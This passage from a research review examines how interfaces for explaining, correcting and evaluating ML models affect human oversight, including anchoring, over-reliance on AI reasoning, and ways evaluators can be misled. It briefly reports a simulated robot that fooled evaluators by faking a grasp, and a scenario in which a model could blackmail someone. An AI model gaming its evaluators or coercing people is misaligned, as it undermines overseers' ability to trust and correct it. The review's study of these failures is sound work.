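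The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and rarely includes others by mistake.

| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | – |
| F1 gain per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
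| Understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug users improved their classifiers about twice as much per action as the comparison group did, and their final classifiers were better. They also scored 52% higher on understanding and did not report a greater workload.

However, the order reverses in the row for all words. Text classifiers often use every word they find, so after the experiment the researchers retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled. The people who had only labelled messages then had the better classifiers, because they had supplied about four times as many labels. When the researchers compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group's classifiers were never better.

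When retrained on only the 47 labels from EluciDebug users, the classifier scored 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 those users had reached with labels and word edits together. This suggests that the edits mostly made up for the shortness of the word list, which was limited so that people could read it. The label-only group's labels gave 0.77 with 10 words and 0.94 with all of them, so limiting the list lowered accuracy more than the explanations raised it. Editing words still has a clear advantage when there are no labelled messages yet, for instance when Alice creates a new folder.

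The gain in understanding may also be smaller than it looks. In the test, people read 12 short messages and explained how a classifier would sort each one. EluciDebug users had a list of the classifier's important words, while the others had only the messages it had learned from. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Neither group understood the role of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8), although EluciDebug showed it in a bar chart beside every prediction.

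### Anchoring on a weak model

The EluciDebug experiment added explanations and word editing at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations when people could only give labels. In active learning, the model selects the cases it is least sure about for a person to label. The model in this study used census data, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year.

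The researchers divided 36 people from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk into three equal groups. One group saw only the profile of the person in each case. Another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Everyone labelled 20 cases for an early model and 20 for a later one. The early model had learned from two examples and was 50% to 55% accurate, while the later one had learned from about 200 examples.

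| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with early model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Correct labels, early model | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early model's accuracy after 20 labels | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Agreement with later model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Later model's accuracy after 20 labels | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

Explanations did not improve the model at either stage. People agreed with it more often when they saw more of its reasoning, even when it was barely more accurate than a coin toss. But each group made only 240 judgements of the early model's cases, so the gap between 58.3% and 62.9% agreement is 11 judgements and could easily be due to chance.

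Better evidence comes from comparing people who were good at the task with people who were bad at it. Ghai and colleagues looked for anchoring, the tendency of a person's judgement to move towards an answer they have already seen. Among people who had done well on practice cases, those who saw explanations gave more correct labels than those who saw only predictions. Among people who had done badly, those who saw explanations gave fewer correct labels and more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. Someone who knows how income relates to occupation can recognise a bad weighting in the chart, while someone who doesn't may take the chart as a reason to agree.

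Anchoring is especially harmful in training because an anchored label repeats the model's own prediction but is treated as new evidence. Active learning makes this worse because it selects the cases where that prediction is least reliable.

The explanations also took more mental effort. With the early model, people who saw them rated their workload at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for people who saw only the profile. The increase was clear only among people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more closely. People who dislike demanding thinking were less satisfied when they had explanations. The explanations did help people adjust their trust to the model's quality. People who saw them were wary of the early model and trusted the later one more.

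This was only half of explanatory debugging, because the model never received corrections to its explanations. People could comment on the charts, and their comments show what they would have changed. About 45% of the 258 comments contained nothing usable. The most common request, in 81 comments, was to change a feature's weight, for example to count marital status "somewhat less". Those comments typically mentioned one feature, and only one person asked for a feature that wasn't on the chart. Ten comments were about combinations of features, such as working hours mattering less in farming.

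People's corrections were vague and mostly limited to what the display showed them. Ghai and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first, or showing part of the explanation without the prediction.

### Explanations without a way to reply

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who had no way to correct them. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), which reports two experiments with 180 people each, again with hockey and baseball messages. Half the people saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. In each half, a third of the people could not reply, a third confirmed or corrected the prediction, and a third named three words that the model should use. The model was about 76% accurate in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

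With the weaker model, explanations raised frustration and lowered trust, while letting people reply lowered frustration and raised trust, so the worst combination was an explanation with no way to reply. But the prediction was only partly right, because explanations raised frustration about as much for people who could reply as for people who couldn't. In their written answers, people mostly blamed the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words had exposed. With the better model, explanations had no clear effect on frustration. Asking people to name words without showing them an explanation lowered trust, compared with neither asking nor explaining.

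After each experiment, the researchers applied people's feedback to the model. The words people named raised the weaker model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and their labels raised it by 7.1. Seeing explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points, but it influenced which words people named. With the weaker model, 28% of the words named by people who had seen explanations matched the model's own, compared with 21% for people who had not. With the better model, the figures were 52% and 40%. This looks like mild anchoring, though a person who sees a good word may simply agree with it.

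Many people also believed the model was learning when it wasn't. In the first experiment, 53% of those with no way to reply expected the model to correctly sort a message it had sorted wrongly before. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes, and others thought such programs improve as they run. People who believe this may not bother to report errors.

Giving feedback can lower people's trust in a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 photographs from a supposed face detector. The researchers had drawn the detector's boxes themselves and included errors in 18 photographs. Some people only marked each photograph as right or wrong. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between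 rounds. Over three rounds, errors became rarer, stayed constant or became more common, depending on the group.

People who corrected the detector's boxes trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, even when it seemed to improve. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because fixing an error takes more effort than approving a correct result, so people remember the errors better.

This appears to contradict Smith-Renner and colleagues, who found that letting people reply raised their trust in a weak model. The results may differ because their participants had to reply to every message, whether or not it was correct, so replying didn't draw special attention to errors. Lower trust also isn't obviously bad. Someone who approves an agent's work may need to be more suspicious of it, and a developer who judges interfaces by how much people trust them could reject the one that collects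 better feedback.

### Why simple models were easy to correct

In a naive Bayes classifier, each word has a number for each folder. EluciDebug can show that number, let the user change it and use the new number directly in the calculation. The explanation is therefore sound without being simplified, and an edit takes effect at once because nothing needs retraining. The model in the income study was almost as simple, with each bar's length equal to a feature's value multiplied by its weight.

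A neural network has no single number for "hockey". Researchers can estimate which parts of an input mattered, for example by changing them and measuring the effect on the output. They can show the result in the same kind of bar chart, but shortening a bar doesn't change the network.

Teso and colleagues describe several ways to train a model on such an edit. One is to add data: if a person says that marital status is irrelevant, software can copy the case, change only the marital status and keep the same label. Another is to add a penalty to the training objective when the model relies on features the person has ruled out. Both methods move the model toward the person's correction, but unlike in EluciDebug, the person can't count on an immediate and predictable effect.

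Another approach builds the editable part into the network. A concept bottleneck model converts its input into concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then makes its prediction from these concepts. A person can overwrite a concept that is wrong. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model for the second stage, which lets people add or remove concepts and give more general guidance in words. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts editable concept layers into an existing language model.

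Overwriting a concept doesn't always change the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues showing that a model may learn to carry the same information by other routes, which the edit doesn't affect. The paper itself found that methods for changing a language model's internals could not correct its errors, even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. So a developer can know that the model contains the right information and still be unable to make the model use it.

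### Editing a language model's written reasoning

A language model's closest equivalent to EluciDebug's word list is its written reasoning, which a person can read and change before the model answers. In *Co-CoT* (2025), the model numbers its steps and prompts the user for edits. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an interface in which each step makes sense on its own. When a user corrects a step, the model writes a new answer that keeps the earlier steps that were correct.

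In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of editing with 16 people. Their prototype, HIPPO, arranges the reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 model as a tree of topics. Users can edit, add or delete branches, and HIPPO pauses to ask a question when the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as a travel budget. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. For comparison, the participants also used a version that showed the reasoning as editable plain text. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money.

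People felt more in control with HIPPO (5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.19) and more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25, compared with 4.69). Their satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly. They rarely edited anything unless HIPPO asked them a question. With plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I don't know where to start." One participant felt that so many questions made the model seem less capable.

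Editing also affected how critically people read the answer. Seven people said they were more cautious after using HIPPO, and seven said they were less cautious. One of the less cautious people trusted the answer to match their feedback because they had spent more time on the reasoning. This trust could lead to false approvals if the model hadn't used the feedback as they assumed. The study can't show whether false approvals occurred, because the dilemmas have no right answers.

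Other experiments suggest that models often don't act on edits to their reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often it did either. Sentences from another model changed the immediate plan in roughly two thirds of cases but had little effect on the final action. These edits often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model continued without using them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Replacements that the model generated itself had more influence, but a person's corrections always come from outside the model.

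Long reasoning is also repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting or changing a single step rarely mattered, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Jia and Mu found much the same with planted errors in easy maths problems. This helps when the text contains a mistake, but it may also lead the model back to its original conclusion after a person has corrected one.

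### Editing a description of the model's internal state

A newer method lets people edit a description of the network's activations instead of its written reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the activation.

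This lets people change the network by editing a description. The second model converts the original and edited descriptions into activations, and software adds the difference between them to the running model's activation. The researchers used this to check that the descriptions were causally linked to the output, for example by changing a planned rhyme word from "rabbit" to "mouse".

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried such edits on reasoning about maths problems, using a small Qwen3 model. Each edit replaced the last paragraph of a description, which predicts what the model will write next. One version predicted that the model would doubt its work, and the other that it would continue with the solution. Vitenko then counted how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait":

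| Edit | Where the model had continued normally | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Predict doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Predict continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits changed the model's behaviour in the direction their text described, and random changes didn't have the same effect. But in most cases the model did what it would have done without the edits. Vitenko kept the edits weak on purpose, because stronger ones suppressed doubt regardless of their text.

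The descriptions are also much less sound than EluciDebug's word list. The reconstructions captured 63% of the variation in the activations on web and chat text, but only 30% on reasoning traces. One description was right that the model had found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence that wasn't in the trace.

A correction can also do harm in cases the person didn't consider. Vitenko averaged the "continue" edits from a single trace and applied the result throughout the model's reasoning on other problems. On grade-school maths, the model wrote 45.8% less text and lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, depending on model size. The harder problems may have needed some of the checks that the edit removed. The edits were fixed templates, so the experiment didn't test whether evaluators could read the descriptions and choose good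 edits themselves.

### Corrections in plain language

Language models can also accept corrections that don't edit an existing explanation. *Talking Back* (2025) points out that people can use free text to introduce ideas the system had no feature for. For example, a doctor who prefers one explanation of a diagnosis to another might mention how a patient's history interacts with the current symptoms. Similarly, no single bar on the income model's chart could have expressed the comment about working hours in farming.

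*FLEx* (2026) adds a check that the correction works. People write explanations of a language model's errors, and the system runs the model again with each explanation until one corrects the response. It then reuses the successful explanations to guide the model on later questions. Feedback given this way is more likely to take effect than an edit to a reasoning step, which the model may ignore. But an explanation that corrects one answer may make others worse. Ghai and colleagues mention the same danger when people edit a few features, since the resulting model often fits the cases they looked at but fails on new ones. To catch this, a developer would also have to test each correction on questions that the model already answered correctly.

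## Choosing which behaviour to show

An interface can mislead an evaluator even when everything it shows is accurate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object, an example Lang and Forré later used. The robot had learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. The clips showed what the hand had done, but from an angle at which a near miss looked like a grasp.

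A camera flattens a scene, because everything along one line of sight lands on the same point of the image. If an object is a metre from the camera and the hand stops 20 centimetres in front of it, the hand covers the object much as it would in a real grasp and looks only 25% larger. Someone who judges a clip in a few seconds will probably miss the difference and reward the behaviour as a successful grasp.

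A second camera at the side would have shown the gap, so evaluators could have told near misses from grasps and rewarded only the grasps. But a hand that touches an object without gripping it can look right from both angles, so evaluators would also have needed to see the hand lift the object. OpenAI instead drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth, and says this dealt with the problem.

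### Clip length and selection

Longer clips give evaluators more context but take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Cutting clips to less than a second or two saved people hardly any time. Short clips can also confuse people, which may explain why the agent they trained on the arcade game Qbert never learned to beat the first level. Simulated evaluators, which avoided this confusion by choosing between clips using the game's real score, eventually trained an agent that played about as well as one trained on the score directly.

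The two clips in a pair also almost never began from the same situation, so an evaluator might prefer a clip because the robot was already upright at the start rather than because of how well it moved.

Software also has to choose which of many thousands of clips to show a person. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of people's choices, then showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This should avoid wasting people's time on pairs whose answer the models can already predict. In tests with simulated evaluators, however, this method did worse than random selection on some tasks, so disagreement between models is only a rough guide to how useful an answer will be for training.

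The stage of training the clips come from also matters. In another simulated test, the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies went on and on. An agent at the start of training doesn't play such long rallies, so the evaluator never saw them in the early clips and couldn't mark them down. Collecting clips throughout training lets the evaluator respond to new bad habits as they appear.

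### Displaying the agent's uncertainty or its performance

An interface can also show people how the training is going. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested two such displays with TAMER. In this method, a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these reactions and chooses the move with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that people already consider a move's consequences when they judge it.

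The researchers recruited people online to train a Tetris-playing agent as often as they liked over seven days. After exclusions, 51 trainers remained. One group saw only the game, another also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, and a third saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The agent learned the same way in all three groups and had no access to either chart, so the charts could affect it only through the trainers.

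| | Game only | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Moves during training (game only = 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Key presses (game only = 1) | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Both charts made people train for longer and give more feedback. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback and trained the worst agents, although the differences in final score were not statistically significant. Per move, they pressed keys about 1.4 times as often as the game-only group, and people who saw the performance chart about 0.3 times as often.

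The way the researchers calculated uncertainty suggests why the extra feedback might not have helped:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances from the current Tetris board to the three most similar boards that have already received feedback. For example, if the distances are 2, 4 and 10, the uncertainty is 3.8. One key press adds the current board to the list, so the distances become 0, 2 and 4 and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. Approval and disapproval lower it by the same amount, whether or not the trainer is right, so a trainer who wants to shrink the bar can press either key.

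Li, Whiteson and colleagues suspected that some trainers did this. After the first few hundred moves, people with the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a much wider range of boards than the other trainers did. The researchers then simulated distracted trainers by taking the game-only group's records and adding random approval or disapproval to a quarter of the moves that had received no feedback. The resulting agents had about the same final scores and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. Distraction could therefore explain the poor scores, but they might have another cause.

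In the uncertainty group, trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to have agents with lower scores (a correlation of −0.73). Perhaps the more empathetic trainers tried harder to reassure the agent. But only 38 trainers across all three groups filled in the questionnaire, and this was one of 24 correlations that the researchers calculated.

The paper sums up the experiment with a management saying, "you get what you measure". This seems to favour the performance chart, but that chart needs a score, such as lines cleared, and most developers who rely on human feedback don't have one. They could plot the reward model's score instead, but a rising line would then show only that the agent was getting higher scores from the reward model, not necessarily that it was getting better at the task.

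### Comparing an agent before and after feedback

After giving feedback, people may need to decide whether to keep the updated agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared four ways of informing that decision. They recruited 308 people through the research site Prolific and analysed the results from 280 of them.

The agent moved around a small grid containing coloured balls and lava. It gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed a replacement from a set of ready-made agents, choosing the one that agreed most with all the corrections so far. The researchers warned everyone that a replacement could be worse than the current agent.

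The 69 people in the control group only read that the agent had been updated, and could not refuse the update. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. Of these, 62 saw the board on which they had just given feedback, 76 saw a random board, and 73 saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most. To find out which agent was better, the researchers averaged each agent's scores over 18 boards.

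| | Same board | Board chosen for contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the update was no improvement over the 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Correct choice for the feedback board when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Agreement that the display "helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Overall satisfaction with the explanation | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People who saw the same board accepted 58% of the updates they should have refused, compared with 27% for people who saw the contrasting board. When an update was an improvement, the two groups did about equally well. The contrast group also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group.

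The people in the same-board group were the best at judging whether the agent had improved on the board they saw. But the system had picked the new agent because it matched their corrections, the latest of which came from that board, so the replay was likely to make the agent look better than it was overall. In the control group, where every update took effect, 74% of updates improved the score on the feedback board, but only 65% improved the average over all boards.

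Showing the board with the biggest difference can also mislead people, because that board isn't typical. Suppose a new agent is one point better on 17 boards and ten points worse on the last. It is better on average, by about 0.4 points, but the contrast display would show only its one failure, so people would probably reject it. Contrast still worked well in this experiment.

A developer would also find it hard to copy the method exactly, because Solomon and colleagues used the true scoring rule to find the contrasting board. Without that rule, software could look for situations where the two agents act differently, but a large difference in behaviour may matter little to the user. The agents also didn't learn anything during the study; the system only swapped one ready-made agent for another. And the test statistics are too large to have come from one result per person, so the tests treated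 each person's repeated choices as independent. The difference between 42% and 73% is big enough to take seriously, but the p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

The last two rows of the table show that asking users what they think of an interface can mislead the person evaluating it. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration. On the question about seeing the effect of feedback, replays of the same board scored significantly higher than either alternative, so a developer who relied on that question would have chosen the display with which people accepted most of the bad updates. People's answers were reasonable, because a replay of the same board is the clearest way to see what a correction did there, but it doesn't show whether the agent got better overall. To measure how well people can judge that from a display,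 a developer has to include some updates that are known to be harmful and count how many of them people accept.

Solomon and colleagues suggest using both demonstrations, one to show the effect of the feedback and the other to help people decide whether to keep the update. They did not test the combination.

### Comparing groups of behaviours

Software chose what people saw in all these experiments, but Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let evaluators choose for themselves in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their interface arranges the clips from a round of training in a circular tree, with similar movements on the same branch. The evaluator clicks on two branches to play their clips side by side, removes any that don't belong, and marks one group as better. Coloured lines on the tree show which clips the evaluator has already compared,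 and grey lines suggest pairs on which the reward models disagree. The interface hides the models' predicted scores so that they can't influence the evaluator, which should avoid the anchoring that Ghai and colleagues looked for in their income study.

An overview can help people notice which comparisons are missing. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. At first it mostly falls over, so the obvious comparison is between standing and lying on the ground. If evaluators make only that comparison, the robot will learn to stand still. Evaluators also need to find a clip of it crawling forward and mark that as better than lying still.

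A single group comparison produces several preferences for training. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the system draws eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers tried using every possible pair (40 in this example), agents often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison. They spent 21 minutes with each, training a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right.

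| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

People produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, but one decision about two groups counts as several preferences, so this figure measures training data rather than human judgement. The robots' average reward was 60.9% higher, and the group interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and one called it "more cognitively demanding". The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's announcement, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, opens by saying that the method improves training by 60% and mentions only later that the number of test subjects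 was limited.

The paper's headline figure, a 69% improvement, comes from simulated evaluators on six tasks. The simulated user of the group interface used the true rewards to choose what to compare, and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. The simulated pairwise user had to compare whatever pairs the software offered. The 69% improvement is therefore partly due to knowing the true rewards, which real evaluators don't have.

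In a further simulation, the researchers gave each method the same number of preferences. The group interface's lead over pairs was then no longer statistically significant, and groups chosen by software did worse than pairs. So comparing groups seems to help by giving more data for the same effort, rather than by being better in itself, and it may also help if the evaluator chooses the groups well.

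Kompatscher and colleagues think people make fewer mistakes with groups because random errors in judging individual clips tend to cancel out. But an error that affects every clip won't cancel. If all the clips of the robot hand came from the same bad angle, a branch of near misses would look like successful grasps, and one click would record several false preferences. The researchers also advise showing fewer than 200 clips at a time and doubt that the design would scale to large language models. A person can take in a group of two-second clips at a glance, but not a group of long written traces.

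### Showing the reward function

Sometimes clips of familiar situations can't reveal a problem, because the agent behaves correctly in all of them. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who always stop for a person crossing the road with dogs. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, even a plastic bag. All four rules fit the data. If the car learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it may not stop for a dog on its own, but it will behave correctly in every recorded scene.

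The REVEALE method shows a person what the learned reward function gives weight to in a familiar scene. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a shorter account by the researchers who developed REVEALE, describes a car that might give a weight of 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination of both and 0.1 to other objects. The low weight on dogs suggests that the car might ignore a lone dog, so the person can reject the explanation without waiting for this to happen. The system then shows the explanation for another reward function that fits the data, and the person picks the better of the two.

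Each such choice rules out every reward function whose explanation would be closer to the rejected one. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Mahmud and colleagues prove that a choice between two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average:

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of choices needed to rule out $x$% of the possible reward functions. Seven choices are enough to rule out 99%. The proof assumes that the person never chooses wrongly. The method gives a probability of zero to any reward function it has ruled out, so a single wrong choice could permanently exclude the correct one.

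The researchers tried REVEALE on five simple simulated tasks. On the task with the dogs, a car trained only on ranked examples of driving earned an average reward of −4.19, where the best possible was −2.00. With feedback on explanations, it earned −2.01. On tasks with weighted-sum rewards like this one, adding examples beyond 128 didn't improve accuracy, because further examples from the same source didn't include the missing situations.

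But one kind of explanation, a saliency map, made the car perform much worse, with an average reward of −15.6. The map was sound but incomplete, in Kulesza's terms, because it showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not in which direction. It could show that dogs mattered, but not whether the car should stop for them or drive on.

No human testers took part in these experiments, and the feedback always agreed with the intended reward. Real people might struggle to choose between two lists of weights, or accept the first list because it looks reasonable.

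A pair of examples may be easier to follow than a list of weights. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, Wehner (2023) proposes showing something the agent did next to an alternative, with the reward for each. In his example, a car gets a reward of 4 when it drives straight ahead and 2 when it swerves. Someone who sees both might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving. It might instead penalise getting close to the other lane, and people can't tell which from this pair alone. They could tell from a second pair, for instance one in which the car swerves the other way. Once people find a flaw, they can give new demonstrations that target it.

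Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested how informative such pairs are, again without human participants. They trained a separate model, as a stand-in for a person, to predict rewards from the pairs. Its predictions on new behaviour moved closer to the learned reward function but did not match it perfectly. A person would have to learn what the function rewards, as the model did, and also notice that it rewards the wrong thing.

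## Reliance on the reasons an AI gives

Someone who judges a language model's answer usually also sees the reasons the model gives for it. These reasons may help them find a mistake, or they may make a wrong answer look right.

People rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. They under-rely on it when they reject a right answer, and over-rely on it when they accept a wrong answer or reason that they would have rejected on their own. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone has still given a false approval, but the AI didn't cause it. So an experiment that measures over-reliance needs a comparison group that works without the AI.

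### Why average accuracy hides over-reliance

The effect of an AI's help on people's average accuracy has two parts:

$$\text{change} = (\text{share AI right} \times \text{change when right}) + (\text{share AI wrong} \times \text{change when wrong})$$

Suppose an AI is right in 60% of cases, and that seeing its reasons raises people's accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong. The average change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, so the reasons seem to have no effect, although people now approve more of the AI's errors. If the AI were right in 90% of cases, the same reasons would raise average accuracy by 7.5 points. A developer who tests an explanation on easy cases could conclude that it helps, then use it on hard cases where it doesn't.

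### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured both parts. The task in their study was to decide whether a single sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. The study treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer for each sentence.

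The researchers trained another Gemini model to check the sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. Software makes sure the quotes appear in the search results. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The share of valid runs that gave that verdict served as the AI's confidence.

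The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people hired through Prolific were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. A developer would want people to judge those sentences, so the researchers looked for the best way to help people do so.

They divided people into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw a debate. Everyone could also search the web. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences:

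| What people saw | Average accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases (debate) | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

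(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without the AI, but only 67.3% fits the figures in the other two columns. The 45% is a calculation from the rest of its row.)

Search results with quotes helped people when the AI was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than chance when it was wrong. Because the gain and the loss nearly cancelled, average accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

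Much of the harm seems to come from showing a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score. When the AI was wrong, people who saw quotes and reasoning without a verdict did somewhat worse than the unaided group, but not significantly. People who saw only a verdict didn't do significantly worse either. A verdict with a confidence score caused significant over-reliance, even though the display would have described the AI's confidence as low for all 280 sentences.

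There is only weak evidence that careless raters explain this result. The instructions warned people several times that the AI could be wrong, and people took longer with every kind of help than without it. In a follow-up, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus made unaided people more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%). But with the same bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided people.

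The way the researchers chose which reasoning to show may have contributed. They took the runs that reached the most common verdict and showed the reasoning from the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on fact-checkers' preferences. When the verdict was wrong, this could have selected the most convincing argument for it.

Quotes are safer partly because they can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted cases by the AI's final verdict, so its "wrong" cases may include a lot of good evidence.

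The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes are the best kind of help. Where the AI was wrong, the drop in accuracy from reasoning with verdicts had a p-value below 0.001. The overall gain from quotes had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest evidence when comparing nine kinds of help. Average accuracy was also not significantly higher with quotes than with reasoning with verdicts.

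In the debate, people saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help people when the AI was right. The researchers suspect that people ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other display. This was also a weak test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

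### Combining people with the AI

The researchers then combined the AI's judgements with people's, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of people otherwise. The combined system was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences when people were unaided and 91.3% when they saw search results and quotes. The AI alone was right on 87.7%.

All of this improvement comes from the 280 uncertain sentences. The AI was right on about 169 of them, the unaided majority on about 200, and the majority with quotes on about 237.

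However, much of the improvement in the last step could have come from practice rather than from the quotes. The ratings behind the 91.3% came from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practice. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences. In a still later round, practised raters without any help were right on 74.1% of them. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they tested the system, which probably inflates the result slightly.

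In that last round, quotes no longer made a significant difference. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotes. Showing people everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI's searches can help practised raters less, and their accuracy can fall further if they defer to an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time.

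### Whether readers notice flawed reasoning

The main hope in showing an AI's reasons is that readers will spot any errors in them. Some people say they do, including a participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) who reported, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But the study found no difference in over-reliance between its three explanation conditions, and participants said they used the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%).

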